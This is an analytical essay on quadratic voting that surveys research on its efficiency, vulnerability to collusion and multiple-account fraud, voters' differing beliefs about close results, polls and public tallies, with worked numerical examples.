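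With two voters, quadratic voting can choose the option with less total value when one option is the favourite. If values are distributed evenly from −$100 to +$200, as before, and the result flips at exactly zero net votes, there is an equilibrium in which supporters buy 0.029 votes per dollar of value and opponents buy 0.058, so people on both sides buy between 0 and about 5.8 votes. A voter's votes matter only if the other voter is on the opposite side, which has a probability of one third for a supporter and two thirds for an opponent. An extra vote is therefore twice as likely to be decisive for an opponent, so opponents buy twice as many votes for the same value.

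For instance, a supporter with a value of +$150 buys 4.3 votes and loses to an opponent with a value of −$100, who buys 5.8, so the group misses a net gain of $50. Averaged over all pairs of values, expected inefficiency is 1/35, or about 2.9%. Under majority rule, it is about 11.4% if a coin toss breaks ties, but also only 2.9% if ties go to the proposal, which everyone knows is the favourite. So in this example QV, without any adjustment, does as well as a majority rule whose tie-break was chosen in advance to suit the distribution.

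In a large electorate, this difference between ordinary supporters and opponents disappears, because removing one person hardly changes the composition of the rest. Lalley and Weyl say that Weyl's approximate calculations and simulations suggest very little inefficiency with thousands of voters and reasonable assumptions about values. Committees and small associations have no similar assurance. How well QV works for them depends on the distribution of values and the number of members.

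### More than two options

The simplest way to extend QV to three or more options is to let people buy votes for any of them and choose the one with the most votes. This can fail in the same way as an ordinary election. If everyone expects a contest between A and B, a vote for C has almost no chance of changing the result. C's supporters therefore buy votes for A or B, and C loses even if it has the largest total value. Any two options can become the front-runners simply because everyone expects them to.

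Eguia, Immorlica and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiency in Collective Decision-Making via Quadratic Transfers*, solve this by also letting people buy votes against options. A voter pays a fixed multiple of the square of the votes cast for or against each option, and the other voters share the payment. The outcome is a lottery, in which option k wins with probability

e^(V_k) / (e^(V_1) + … + e^(V_m)),

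where V_k is the net vote for option k and m is the number of options. With two options, a lead of one vote gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of five votes gives more than 99%.

One theorem applies when voters' values are independent, no two options have the same average value, and a mild technical condition holds. As the group grows, the probability that the option with the largest total value wins approaches one, and each person's payment shrinks towards zero. This holds in every equilibrium in which all voters follow the same plan.

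To see how votes against an option help, suppose that options 1, 2 and 3 are ranked from highest to lowest average value. Option 3 is worse on average than whatever people expect to replace it, so it receives more votes against than for. Similarly, option 1 receives more votes for than against. In a large group, option 1 becomes far more likely to win than option 3, so the realistic alternative to option 2 is option 1. People prefer option 1 to option 2 on average, so option 2 also receives more votes against than for, and option 1 wins.

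The lottery also removes the need for extremists. Under the rule with a sharp cutoff, nobody has a reason to add to a safe lead, so the lead stops growing when one keen opponent could just afford to reverse it. Under the lottery, an extra vote always slightly raises the chance of winning, so supporters keep adding to the lead. Suppose there are two options, the price is the square of the votes, no voter's value exceeds $1, and the better option is worth 10 cents more on average. With 10,000 voters, the first-order conditions give a lead of about 5.2 votes and a 99.5% chance of the right result. With a million voters, the lead is about 9.3 votes. No single voter would pay enough to reverse either lead. Eguia and colleagues also point out that a few irrational voters can't change the result in a large enough group. But the lottery sometimes picks the wrong option even when everyone behaves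 as expected.

Their numerical example has 300 voters and three options. Each voter values the options at either 3, 2 and 0 or 0, 2 and 3, and the two types are about equally common. The middle option is nobody's favourite, but its total value is about 600, compared with about 450 for each of the others. It wins more than 96% of the time under their rule, but never wins if everyone instead casts a single vote for their favourite.

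Eguia and colleagues don't recommend the rule as a general method for democracies. They assume that people are neutral about financial risk and that a dollar matters equally to everyone, which is more plausible for the member firms of a chamber of commerce than for citizens with unequal wealth. They also warn that the rule can be inefficient in small groups.

### What each voter has to know

The large-group results, both for two options and for many, require voters to act alone. In the example with 10,000 voters, no opponent with a value of −$60 would spend $100 to reverse the result alone, but two could reverse it together by each buying just over five votes for about $25. The results also require voters' values to be independent. If they aren't, supporters and opponents may disagree about how close the vote is.

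Voters must also know what each option is worth to them. A supporter might value a proposed road at +$50 without knowing, as someone else does, that it would flood every winter. That value could change if the supporter learned about the flooding, and votes proportional to such values could add up to a large total for a road that no informed voter would want. *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (2024) describes a mechanism that builds on quadratic transfers and bases the decision on participants' forecasts as well as their preferences, but whoever runs it needs some information in advance. Ordinary QV collects only votes, so the person who knows about the flooding can influence the result only by buying votes.

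## Free-riding among voters on the same side, and the advantage of organised groups

When one of the keen households on the street buys a vote for car-free Sundays, the other keen household benefits just as much. If the vote has a one-in-five chance of changing the outcome, it is worth $16 to the two households together, but the buyer counts only its own $8. In a large electorate, other people get nearly all the benefit of a vote. If 500 people each value a proposal at $1, a supporter who buys a vote gets only 1/500 of its benefit to their side.

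In the private-values model, this free-riding does no harm as long as everyone does it, because votes stay proportional to values when all voters ignore their allies' gains. Goodman and Porter (2020) point out in their critique of QV, *Will quadratic voting produce optimal public policy?*, that the outcome can be optimal if every voter understates their preferences to the same extent.

QV relies on this free-riding. Suppose three people value a proposal at +10 each and five others value it at −5 each. The total is +5, so the group should accept it, and if everyone acts alone it passes by 30k votes to 25k. If both sides overcame free-riding completely, each supporter would count their side's whole gain of 30 and buy 30k votes, and each opponent would likewise buy 25k. The opponents would then win by 125k to 90k, because they have more people to share the cost. Efficiency therefore requires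 everyone to free-ride equally, and it fails when some groups are better than others at acting together.

### What a group buys when it acts as one

Suppose M people on the same side have a total value of U, and choose their purchases together. They pick v₁ to v_M to make

p·U·(v₁ + … + v_M) − (v₁² + … + v_M²)

as large as possible. One more vote from any member is worth p·U to the group and costs 2v_i, so

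v_i = p·U/2 = k·U.

Each member buys k·U votes, as many as a single voter who valued the outcome at U. Together they cast M·k·U votes, M times the k·U they would have cast if each had acted alone. All members buy the same number, even if some care more than others, because V votes cost the group least (V²/M) when split evenly. Weyl derives the same multiplier.

Suppose 500 unorganised supporters of a proposal have values of +1, and 100 opponents have values of −1. The opponents belong to ten groups of ten, and each group acts as one. Each supporter buys k votes, for a total of 500k, and each opponent buys 10k votes, for a total of 1,000k. The opponents win by two to one, although the proposal's total value is +400. Each opponent pays 100 times as much as each supporter.

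This calculation assumes that the chance of a vote deciding the outcome stays fixed, but changing that chance equally for everyone would not affect who wins. The opponents would win if they formed groups of any size above five. In a single group, 23 opponents would be enough, because each would buy 23k votes, for a total of 529k. In general, M people acting as one have the same weight as M² people who care equally but act alone.

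The supporters could organise too. In pairs they would tie with the opponents, and in groups of ten they would win by 5,000k to 1,000k. If groups within each side are the same size, the side with less total value wins when the ratio of its group size to the other side's is greater than the ratio of the other side's total value to its own. When the supporters act individually, the opponents' groups are ten times as large, while the supporters' total value is only five times as large.

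### Is majority rule any safer?

In a blog post, *Collusion In Quadratic Voting*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that organised groups have a bigger advantage under QV than under majority rule. Under majority rule, a group can make sure that its members turn out and know which way to vote, but it can't get more than one vote from each of them. Under QV, members can also buy more votes, and their incentive to do so keeps growing with the size of the group. Hanson later added that large groups gain under both rules by trading votes among their members.

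A reader objected that Hanson had it backwards. If x votes cost x^m, the reader argued, a larger m gives people more reason to collude or to buy votes outside the system, and majority rule is the case where m is infinite.

Both have a point, because they are describing different things. If v votes cost v^m, ten allies who care equally multiply their votes by 10^(1/(m−1)) when they stop free-riding on one another. This factor shrinks as m grows. If one keen person has a fixed sum to spend and uses it to pay ten people who would not otherwise vote to buy votes, they get 10^(1−1/m) times as many votes as the keen person would get alone. This factor increases as m grows.

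| Price of v votes | Ten equal allies act as one instead of alone | One person spreads a fixed sum over ten people |
|---|---|---|
| v^1.5 | 100 times as many votes | 2.2 times as many |
| v² | 10 times | 3.2 times |
| v³ | 3.2 times | 4.6 times |
| One person, one vote | no change | 10 times |

Majority rule is therefore more vulnerable than QV to people who pay others for their votes, but less vulnerable to groups whose members already agree and already vote.

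### How large a secret group has to be

Weyl analysed how much harm the M people with the strongest preferences on one side could do as a group in a large electorate. The harm depends on how evenly matched the sides are.

In a balanced vote, the group has to outweigh the random variation in everyone else's votes. With 10,000 voters and a standard deviation of $1, the sum of values typically varies by about $100. Ten colluders with values of $1 each cast 100k votes instead of 10k, where k is the number of votes a voter acting alone casts per dollar of value. The extra 90k votes shift the total by nearly one standard deviation. The group's votes grow with the square of its size and the random variation with the square root of the number of voters, N, so the required group size grows as N^(1/4). In an electorate of a million, the group would need about 32 people. If a few people care enormously,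 so that values have a Pareto tail with α = 3, the required size grows only as N^(1/10).

In an unbalanced vote, a very small group acting together can overturn the result if nobody expects it. In the earlier example with 10,000 voters and values between −$100 and +$200, the supporters' lead settled near 10 votes, because no single opponent would pay more than $100 to overturn it. M opponents acting together can buy those 10 votes for a total of $100/M. Ten opponents who each value the result at slightly more than $1 could therefore buy one vote each for $1 and reverse a decision worth half a million dollars to the voters as a whole.

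Weyl applied the analysis to California's 2008 referendum on same-sex marriage, assuming α = 3, and found that 3 to 7 colluders would be enough if nobody else knew about them. This fits his formula for the unbalanced case, in which M colluders multiply the expected inefficiency by M⁵, so three would raise it from 0.058% to about 14%. Weyl concedes that this is hardly better than older mechanisms that two colluders can defeat. He therefore bases his defence of QV on how hard it would be to keep such a group together and how other voters would react to it.

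#### Defection

Each member of a colluding group pays for votes that mostly benefit the other members, so each would prefer to secretly buy fewer votes while the rest keep the agreement. Suppose the group has ten members, each with a value of $1, in a balanced vote. If they act alone, each buys k votes, and the ten members' purchases together give each an expected net gain of 19k². If they act as one, each buys 10k votes and has an expected net gain of 100k². But a member who secretly buys only k votes while the others each buy 10k has an expected net gain of 181k².

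With 10,000 voters, k² is about 0.2 cents, so the extra 81k² comes to 16 cents on a decision worth $1 to that person. With a million voters, a group would need 32 members to have a similar effect, and a member would gain about 19 cents by defecting. So in a balanced vote, a member of a group just large enough to matter can always gain nearly a fifth of what the decision is worth to them by defecting. That is a serious obstacle for strangers who care only about their own gain, though perhaps not for friends.

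Defection is less of a problem for colluding voters in an unbalanced vote. If two opponents, each with a value of −$60, plan to reverse the result together and one backs out, that person saves about $25 but loses a decision worth $60. Defection matters only if some members care much less than others, because an equal share of the votes may then cost them more than the result is worth. For the California referendum, Weyl calculates that a group whose members all had reason to keep their promises would need nearly 100 people. He expects the authorities to notice a group of that size, especially since the keenest opponents would be wealthy and outspoken. But if values have an upper limit, as in the example with 10,000 voters, he finds that the possibility of defection gives almost no protection against collusion.

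Defection also requires secrecy, since members can't cheat if the others can check what they bought. Park and Rivest, in *Towards Secure Quadratic Voting*, call QV "inherently susceptible to collusion" and show that hiding which side each person voted for isn't enough to prevent it. Suppose one vote costs one cent, and an organiser tells two sympathetic voters to spend exactly $42.13 each. If officials publish a list of the amounts spent, without names, the organiser can look for two entries of $42.13. Together the two voters have cast about 130 votes for $84.26, which would have cost one person $168.52. Park and Rivest therefore want officials to publish only the totals. In their illustration, each voter buys a block of wax whose mass equals the number of votes and drops it into one of two closed containers, and officials melt the contents before weighing them. Goodman and Porter note that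 postal and internet voting would make the problem worse, because people who sell their votes could prove that they had voted as agreed.

#### Other voters' reactions

The 3 to 7 colluders in California succeed because nobody expects them. If voters suspect that a group exists, they think a close result is more likely and buy more votes.

In the example with 10,000 voters, suppose that ten opponents with values of −$100 might act together. They would pay up to $1,000 in total, which buys 100 votes if each of them buys ten. To deter them, the supporters would have to raise their lead from about 10 votes to about 100. By the same reasoning as for a lone extremist, the supporters would do this if they thought the group had about a one in 50 chance of acting. If the group acted more often, the supporters would buy even more votes and the attempt would no longer be worth its cost. A group of ten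 can therefore overturn the result about one time in 50, compared with one in 5,000 for a lone extremist.

This limit rises with the square of the group's size. At about 70 members, or 0.7% of this electorate, the protection is gone, because ordinary voters would not buy enough votes to deter the group even if they were certain it existed. The critical size would be a smaller share of a larger electorate, since for bounded values it grows only as √N.

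For California, Weyl estimates that a group of 100 colluders that voters knew might exist would cause an inefficiency of about 0.5%, and that significant damage would take roughly 1,000. The 0.5% is hard to reconcile with his other results, which imply that inefficiency grows as M^(5/4) at α = 3. At that rate, 100 colluders would multiply the original 0.058% by about 300, bringing it close to 20%. His estimate of 1,000 fits those results much better.

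None of these results has a full proof. Weyl calls them "claims", in which he is at least 90% confident, and derives them from approximations to the equilibrium. Some details contain slips. When the vote is unbalanced and nobody expects the group, he gives its critical size as N^(1/14) for α = 3, but his own derivation gives N^(1/10). The California figures come from the 2015 working paper and depend heavily on the assumed value of α. The 2017 journal version still relies on conjectures, and concludes that only very large-scale collusion is a threat. Georgescu and colleagues describe it more cautiously, as showing that QV is "somewhat robust" against certain forms of collusion and fraud.

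### One person with several accounts

One person who can vote under several names doesn't have to persuade anyone to cooperate. Someone with n accounts can cast v/n votes from each, at a total cost of

n × (v/n)² = v²/n.

A person with ten accounts pays $10 for ten votes instead of $100. Because votes are cheaper, a person with n accounts also buys more of them, n·k·u instead of k·u. The multiplier is the same as for a group of n people, but one person has nobody who can defect.

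Weyl estimates that the voter who cares most in California would need one or two dozen identities to make a significant difference if nobody expected the fraud, and hundreds of thousands if voters at least partly expected it. He argues that the authorities would probably notice even the smaller fraud because it would require large purchases. This assumes that an authority checks who the voters are.

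No authority does this on public blockchains, where many online organisations let holders of a digital token vote on how to run shared software and spend shared funds. Some designers have proposed giving √w votes to a wallet that holds w tokens, so that a holder with 100 times as many tokens has only 10 times as many votes. This uses QV's square root but not its payment. Voters keep their tokens, so their number of votes reflects their wealth rather than how much they care about a particular proposal.

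Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Concave is the New Linear*, prove that no such rule can limit the power of large holders if anyone can open new wallets. If a wallet with m tokens has any votes, someone with a thousand times m tokens can split them across a thousand such wallets and have a thousand times as many votes. Power therefore grows at least in proportion to wealth, whatever formula converts balances into votes.

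Fees don't prevent voters from splitting their tokens across wallets. Suppose it costs c tokens to set up each wallet and vote from it. A wallet that holds x tokens uses up x + c and yields √x votes. Votes per token, √x/(x + c), are highest when x = c, which gives 1/(2√c). If c is 0.01, someone with 10,000 tokens has 100 votes in one wallet, but 50,000 votes if they spread the tokens over half a million wallets. Someone with 100 tokens can get 500 votes by splitting, so the ratio of their votes is 100 to one, the same as the ratio of their tokens. Higher fees reduce both totals by the same proportion, and so do larger minimum balances once holdings are large. A fee that rose with the number of wallets a person owned could stop the splitting, but charging it would require knowing which wallets belong to the same person.

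Bennett and colleagues estimated the cost of such an attack from 50 past votes in five of these organisations. At Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, an attacker would need about $303 million in tokens to match everyone who voted if each token counted as one vote. Under the square-root rule, about $75,000 split across many wallets would be enough, while the same amount in a single wallet would provide only 0.38% of the votes needed. The estimates assume that no extra voters would turn out to resist, but it would take a great many of them to make the attack expensive.

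The only direct remedy is to give each person a single verified identity. Even then, Bennett and colleagues warn, an attacker can buy other people's credentials if they cost less than control of the organisation is worth. They recommend combining the square-root vote with other safeguards, such as a second vote in which each token counts equally.

### Interests that organise in the open

Goodman and Porter argue that organised interests gain an advantage under QV whether information is easy or hard to get. If it is easy to get, people with the same interests can readily find one another and make deals. In their example, 200 people would each lose $1.01 if a proposal passed, one person would gain $100, and three others would gain $1 each. The proposal should fail, because the losses total $202 and the gains $103. With a pivotality of one in 25, the opponents cast 4.04 votes in total. The person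 who would gain $100 buys two votes for $4, and the other three supporters bring the total in favour to 2.06, so the proposal fails.

Goodman and Porter then divide $4 equally among the four supporters. Each buys one vote, and Goodman and Porter calculate that the proposal passes with 4.06 votes. The correct total is about 4.00, just short of what is needed, because once someone has spent $1 on votes, their original contribution of a twenty-fifth of a cent adds almost no votes. The conclusion still holds, since another 8 cents or so would be enough to win. If the four acted as one, they would spend about $17 and cast 8.24 votes.

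Their argument also applies if a rich supporter spends money on persuading other voters instead of paying for their votes directly. Suppose each dollar of campaigning brings in 0.05 votes. The supporter does best to spend the first $100 on 10 votes and anything beyond that on campaigning. Someone with $1,000 would therefore gain 55 votes, 10 bought and 45 from campaigning, instead of the roughly 32 that $1,000 would buy directly. Every large donor would buy the same number of votes and use the rest of the money to increase other people's purchases, much as in a colluding group.

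Kaplow and Kominers (2016), in *Who Will Vote Quadratically?*, argue that *affinity groups*, whose members influence one another's votes through social and psychological ties, can have effects like those of collusion. They also argue that the forces that break up a conspiracy don't apply to these groups, because their members have different motives from conspirators.

The multiplier suggests how strong this effect could be. Suppose a church has 1,000 members who care equally about a proposal, and each values a dollar gained by a fellow member as much as one cent of their own. Each then buys votes as if the proposal were worth about 11 times (1 + 999 × 0.01) what it is worth to them personally. They do this without any agreement that a member could break.

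Votes also cost too little to discourage anyone from buying extra out of loyalty to their group. If each vote has a one-in-a-million chance of changing the outcome, a voter with $10,000 at stake should buy 0.005 votes, at a cost of a few thousandths of a cent. Kaplow and Kominers doubt that ordinary people would calculate this, and expect many to round up to about one vote for one dollar. If even a modest share of voters did so, their votes would far outnumber those of the people who followed the theory. The outcome might then resemble that of majority rule, except that an organisation could ask its members to buy more. A union that persuaded its members to buy three votes each instead of one would triple its weight for an extra $8 per member.

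Weyl's argument that large conspiracies are hard to hide and to hold together applies well to secret deals between strangers, at least when the sides are evenly matched. It applies much less well to unions, churches and trade associations, which have no need to hide and whose members may buy extra votes willingly. Other voters' reactions don't solve the problem either. In the example with 500 supporters and 100 organised opponents, a higher pivotality would lead both sides to buy more votes in the same proportion, so the opponents would still win by two to one unless the supporters organised as well.

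Goodman and Porter go further and conclude that QV is no more likely than majority rule to produce efficient results, but their examples don't establish this. In one, voting costs $1 in time and trouble, and they argue that the 200 people with $1.01 each at stake would still defeat the proposal under majority rule but not under QV. However, with a one-in-25 chance of changing the outcome, each of these people would expect to gain only 4 cents by voting, so they would stay at home under both rules. Goodman and Porter accept that QV could improve decisions where the current system gives too little weight to a minority with a lot at stake, and cite gay rights as an example. They expect it to do worse where concentrated interests, such as government contractors, already have too much influence.

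Goodman and Porter's argument about costly information doesn't involve collusion, so Weyl's reply doesn't apply to it. When it is hard to find out how close a vote will be, people rely on the groups they belong to for that information, and a well-organised group can convince its members that every vote matters. If taxpayers put the chance that one more vote will be decisive at two in a million, and the people who would benefit from a project put it at one in a million, the taxpayers buy twice as many votes for each dollar they stand to gain or lose. They can then block any project whose benefits are less than twice its cost. Goodman and Porter estimate that, if voters were choosing how much to spend on a public service, a difference of this size would waste 50 cents for every dollar spent. That figure treats the demand curve as a straight line. Without this approximation, their assumptions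 give a loss of about 39 cents.

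## When voters hold different beliefs about how close the vote is

Voters can disagree about how close a vote will be even if nobody has organised them. Each voter's own opinion is some evidence of what others think, so supporters of a proposal have reason to think it more popular than its opponents do. If the proposal is likely to win, its opponents therefore have more reason to expect a close result. Lalley and Weyl's proof rules this out by assuming that voters' values are independent.

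The side that expects a closer result buys more votes per dollar of value, so it can win with the smaller total value, like the taxpayers in Goodman and Porter's example. (A similar gap can open when officials have inside knowledge of how the others will vote.)

### A town that doesn't know its own mind

Suppose a town of 900 people is voting on a bypass. There is a 40% chance that opinion is divided, in which case each resident has a two-thirds chance of being in favour. Otherwise opinion is lopsided, and each resident has an eight in nine chance of being in favour. Everyone knows these odds. Supporters would gain $10 on average from the bypass and opponents would lose $10 on average, so the town should build it in either case.

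Each resident uses their own view to update the 40% chance that opinion is divided. The chance that opinion is divided and a given resident is in favour is 0.4 × 2/3 ≈ 0.27, and the chance that it is lopsided and the resident is in favour is 0.6 × 8/9 ≈ 0.53. A supporter therefore puts the chance of divided opinion at 0.27/0.80, or one third. For an opponent, the corresponding figures are 0.13 and 0.07, so the chance of divided opinion is two thirds.

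The result can be close only if opinion is divided. Supporters think there is a one-third chance of that and opponents two-thirds, so opponents think a tie is twice as likely. If we solve for the votes and the chance of a tie together, as in the balanced case with independent values, an extra vote has about a 7.5% chance of being decisive when opinion is divided. Supporters therefore put the overall chance at 2.5%, and opponents put it at 5%. With $10 at stake, a supporter buys about 0.125 votes and an opponent about 0.25.

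| Opinion | Votes for | Votes against | Sum of values | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided | 600 × 0.125 = 75 | 300 × 0.25 = 75 | +$3,000 | Toss-up |
| Lopsided | 800 × 0.125 = 100 | 100 × 0.25 = 25 | +$7,000 | Passes |

Nobody here has made a mistake or could gain by buying a different number of votes. But when opinion is divided, the town rejects the bypass half the time, even though supporters outnumber opponents two to one and care just as much. The expected inefficiency is about 11%. Majority rule would almost certainly approve the bypass in both cases.

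### Why the error limits itself

Weyl calls this the "Bayesian underdog effect". He takes the idea from work on ordinary elections in which voting takes time and trouble. *A Theory of Voter Turnout* (Myatt 2015) shows that supporters of the less popular candidate turn out at a higher rate because they think a tie is more likely than the favourite's supporters do. If voting is equally burdensome for all voters and they care equally about the result, the effect cancels the favourite's whole advantage. A candidate everyone expects to have 60% support then needs more than 60% to be the likely winner.

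Under QV the effect is only about half as strong. Suppose that the only thing voters don't know is the share of supporters in the population. Weyl's equation for the share at which a proposal starts to pass can be rearranged as

odds needed to pass = √(efficient odds × expected odds),

where the odds are the number of supporters per opponent. Both sides in the town care equally, so the efficient odds are 1. Residents expect 80% support on average, which is odds of 4. The bypass therefore needs odds of √4 = 2, or two-thirds support, which is why it was a toss-up when opinion was divided.

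The share needed to pass always lies between the efficient share and the expected one. If the bypass needed more than 80% support, supporters would have better evidence than opponents that it could reach that level. They would then buy more votes per dollar, and the bias would favour them instead. Mistakes therefore happen only when the favourite turns out to be less popular than expected but still deserves to win. Many of these mistakes lose little value, because the two sides' total values are almost equal near the efficient share.

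This reasoning assumes that people know their own values. Residents may misjudge one another, but each still buys votes for the side they prefer. If they were also unsure what the bypass would do, some might buy votes for the wrong side, and the limit would no longer hold.

### How much QV loses in Weyl's examples

Weyl solved several examples for large electorates and found that QV never lost more than 5%.

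| What voters are unsure about | Loss under QV | Loss under majority rule |
|---|---|---|
| The average value, when values follow a bell curve | At most 2.2% | None |
| The share of supporters, when every share is equally likely | At most 3% | Up to 25% |
| California's 2008 referendum, with a standard deviation of 5 points in the vote share | 4% | 47% |
| The same referendum, with a standard deviation of 20 points | 1.2% | 7% |

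Majority rule makes no mistakes in the first example because values are symmetric around their average, so the majority always has the larger total value. Weyl found that the underdog effect grows stronger when individuals differ a great deal, even though one person's opinion is then weak evidence about the rest. The loss stays below 0.5% when individual differences are as large as the uncertainty about the average, and reaches 2.2% only when they are much larger.

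In the California example, 4% of voters are known to oppose a ban on same-sex marriage and would pay $34,000 each on average to defeat it. The other 96% would pay $5,000 each on average, some for the ban and some against it. The ban is efficient only if at least 64% of this larger group support it, but voters expect only about 54% to do so. Under majority rule, the ban passes if 52% of the group support it. Weyl's equation puts the threshold under QV at about 59%, so QV also favours the ban too much, but far less than majority rule does.

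The 5% is the largest loss Weyl found, but losses can be larger. If both sides care equally and support is equally likely to be anything from 50% to 100%, his equation requires 63% support for the proposal to pass, and QV loses about 7% while majority rule loses nothing. Weyl also found that majority rule can do better when one side is likely to have a large majority and both sides care about equally. QV's advantage is greatest when a minority cares much more, because majority rule can then lose nearly everything. Weyl has not proved that there is always a single share of support above which a proposal passes, and he is about 75% confident in such conjectures.

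### What a poll would change

An accurate poll would solve the town's problem. If it showed that two thirds of residents favoured the bypass, the expected odds would fall from 4 to 2 and the odds needed to pass would fall to √2, or about 59% support, so the bypass would pass comfortably. A random sample of 150 people would usually be enough, because the poll would only need to be accurate to within about eight points.

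Weyl lists QV as efficient in large electorates "with large polls", and in all his examples the efficiency loss disappears as uncertainty about the distribution of values goes to zero. But he doesn't model a poll, and he names communication before the vote as a subject for future work.

A very accurate poll creates a different problem. If everyone knows that support is within a point of 67%, a tie at 59% is practically impossible, so voters lose their reason to buy votes. This is the lopsided equilibrium described earlier. The bypass would still almost certainly pass, but by so few votes that a small group could buy enough to defeat it. A good poll therefore reduces the underdog effect but makes the result easier for organised opponents to overturn. This conclusion combines Weyl's separate results, since no model of QV includes both a poll and a colluding group.

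Kaplow and Kominers add that polls are rarely large enough to detect the few people with extreme values, or groups that plan to act together. Such people would also have reason to lie to pollsters, because honest answers would lead others to buy more votes.

The evidence on how people react to polls comes from other voting rules, and it conflicts. In laboratory elections, Herrera, Morelli and Palfrey (2014) found broad support for a partial underdog effect on turnout. Grillo (2017), in *Risk Aversion and Bandwagon Effect in the Pivotal Voter Model*, cites recent studies that found a bandwagon effect, in which polls helped the leader because the majority turned out at a higher rate. A bandwagon effect under QV would tilt the result towards the expected winner. That would do no harm if the expected winner had the larger total value, but it would hurt a keen minority whose total value was larger.

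The evidence is also unclear on how strongly people react to news that a result is settled. Kaplow and Kominers cite research showing that closer elections have somewhat higher turnout, though closer races also bring more publicity and campaigning. A blog post, *so what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020), recounts a dispute in which one researcher reported no effect of forecasts on people's intention to vote. Under QV, people who turn out can also respond by buying fewer votes, which turnout experiments can't measure.

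### Running tallies and past results

Everyone can see a public tally that updates during the vote, but people who vote late learn more from it before they buy than people who vote early. Suppose one of the two keen households on the street voting on car-free Sundays is away. The other has bought four votes for the closure, and two mild households have bought one each against it. The third mild household would normally buy one vote and lose by four to three. If it can see the tally, it can buy 2.1 votes for $4.41 and win a result worth $10 to it. The closure then fails, even though the keen household that voted values it at $40 and the three mild households would lose only $30 in total.

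In *Enhancing Decentralization in Blockchain Decision-Making Through Quadratic Voting and Its Generalization*, Kovalchuk, Rodinko and colleagues (2025) model voters who divide a fixed budget among several proposals under quadratic rules. Voters who can see how everyone else has voted can work out the division that benefits them most, so the researchers recommend keeping the results secret until everyone has voted. Their proof covers only the last voter's choice and leaves out how earlier voters would respond to knowing that others can see their votes.

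*Strategic Vote Timing in Online Elections With Public Tallies* (Yaish, Abramova and Böhme, 2024) models that response, but under majority rule. Each of two candidates has committed supporters, and a third group of swing voters backs whoever is ahead. Committed voters can vote early to influence the swing voters, or wait and save the cost of voting if the result is already decided. If no swing voters arrive in the first round, voting early is the better strategy. Under other conditions, the committed voters all wait until the last moment or mix the two strategies. The model reflects evidence from real tallies, including research the paper cites on Brazil's 2018 presidential election, in which people who could see official results before voting gave more support to the leader.

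If QV had a public running tally, early voters would have to decide how many votes to reveal. A large early purchase might discourage opponents, or it might show them exactly how many votes they need. The tally would also help colluding groups work out how many votes to buy. If it updated after every purchase, an organiser could check that each member had bought the promised number, which would remove the secrecy that makes defection tempting. These effects on groups are inferences from Weyl's analysis of collusion, which does not include a public tally.

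Results from past votes are less useful to a colluding group, because they don't show how many votes it needs this time. But they can give all voters a common starting point for estimating the chance that one vote decides the outcome. Kaplow and Kominers cite Mulligan and Hunter's estimates, based on the record of very close American elections, that this chance is about 1 in 89,000 in a race for the House of Representatives and 1 in 15,000 in a state legislative race. If voters all started from such a figure, their estimates would be less likely to differ by a factor of ten. But each would still have their own opinion as fresh evidence about the current vote, so the underdog effect would remain. No model of QV includes published past results.

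### People who do not calculate

Everything so far assumes that people buy votes to change the outcome. In a large election, that motive is too weak to make anyone vote. If a voter has $10,000 at stake and a one-in-a-million chance of being decisive, a vote under majority rule is worth one cent. Under QV, Kaplow and Kominers calculate that the voter's gain after paying for the votes is p²u²/4, where p is pivotality and u is the value at stake. In this example, the gain is one four-hundredth of a cent. People who vote must do so mainly for other reasons, such as a sense of duty.

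Low turnout doesn't change the result if the trouble of voting and the satisfaction it brings are unrelated to people's values, because those who turn out are then a fair sample. But if one side finds it easier to get to the polls, QV adds up the values of an unrepresentative group. Kaplow and Kominers suggest that QV could itself change who votes, since the calculation might put some people off and having to pay might weaken their sense of civic duty to vote. They offer this as speculation and don't predict which side would lose more voters.

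Kaplow and Kominers also consider what would happen if people turned out only to influence the result. Under majority rule, a person who cares twice as much is then about twice as likely to turn out, so the votes reflect intensity even though nobody can buy extra ones. Under QV, the gain from turning out grows with the square of a person's value, so that person is four times as likely to turn out and also buys twice as many votes. Expected votes therefore grow with the cube of value. Ten people with values of 3 would outvote fifty people with values of 1 by 270 to 50, although the ten people's values total only 30 and the fifty people's total 50. Kaplow and Kominers don't think this matters much in practice, because the same model predicts that hardly anyone would vote.

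Kaplow and Kominers worry more about the voters mentioned earlier, who round up to one vote for one dollar. In their example, a million people turn out and a quarter of them buy one vote each, for a total of 250,000. The other 750,000 calculate carefully. If each has $10,000 at stake, they buy about 0.04 votes each, or 30,000 in total. Even if a tenth of them had $100,000 at stake, their total would be under 60,000. Kaplow and Kominers have not solved for the equilibrium, so these figures are rough, but they would have to be far off for the voters who calculate to cast more votes than those who round up.

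The people who round up might still spend in proportion to how much they care. Someone who cares ten times as much as another voter might spend $10 instead of $1 and get about 3.2 votes instead of one. Votes would then be proportional to the square root of value, as they are under a cubic price, and the result would fall between those of majority rule and ideal QV. With many issues on one ballot, people might also save money by spending nothing on proposals that look hopeless, and a small group could then pass one of them cheaply.

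#### Weyl's models of error and self-expression

Weyl is more optimistic about voters who don't calculate. In one of his models, people overrate their chance of being decisive, especially when it is tiny. In another, they buy extra votes because they enjoy expressing themselves. In both, people who care more still buy more on average, because each person's purchase is proportional to their value times a personal factor that averages 1 and is unrelated to the value.

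This can make QV more reliable when one side is the clear favourite. In the earlier example with 10,000 voters and values between −$100 and +$200, supporters bought so few votes that an opponent could reverse the result for about $100. If people instead bought 0.001 votes per dollar of value because they enjoyed voting, a supporter with a value of $100 would spend one cent. The lead would be 500 votes, and one person would have to pay $250,000 to reverse it. A group would need about fifty of the strongest possible opponents, each paying $100.

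The risk of a wrong decision therefore falls much faster as the electorate grows. When values have a Pareto tail with α = 3, going from 10,000 voters to a million makes the loss 10 times smaller if everyone calculates correctly. Weyl's rates imply that the same increase makes the loss about 600 times smaller if voters have a moderate tendency to overrate their influence, and 10,000 times smaller if they vote to express themselves.

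When the sides are evenly matched, the same behaviour can cause a loss that never disappears. If s is the standard deviation of the personal factor, expected inefficiency in a large electorate approaches

1/2 − 1/(2√(1 + s²)).

At s = 0.5 this is about 5%, and at s = 1 about 15%. Adding voters to a balanced vote doesn't help, because the sum of values and the total of the random errors both typically grow only with the square root of the number of voters. In a lopsided vote, the sum of values grows in proportion to the number of voters and soon far exceeds the errors.

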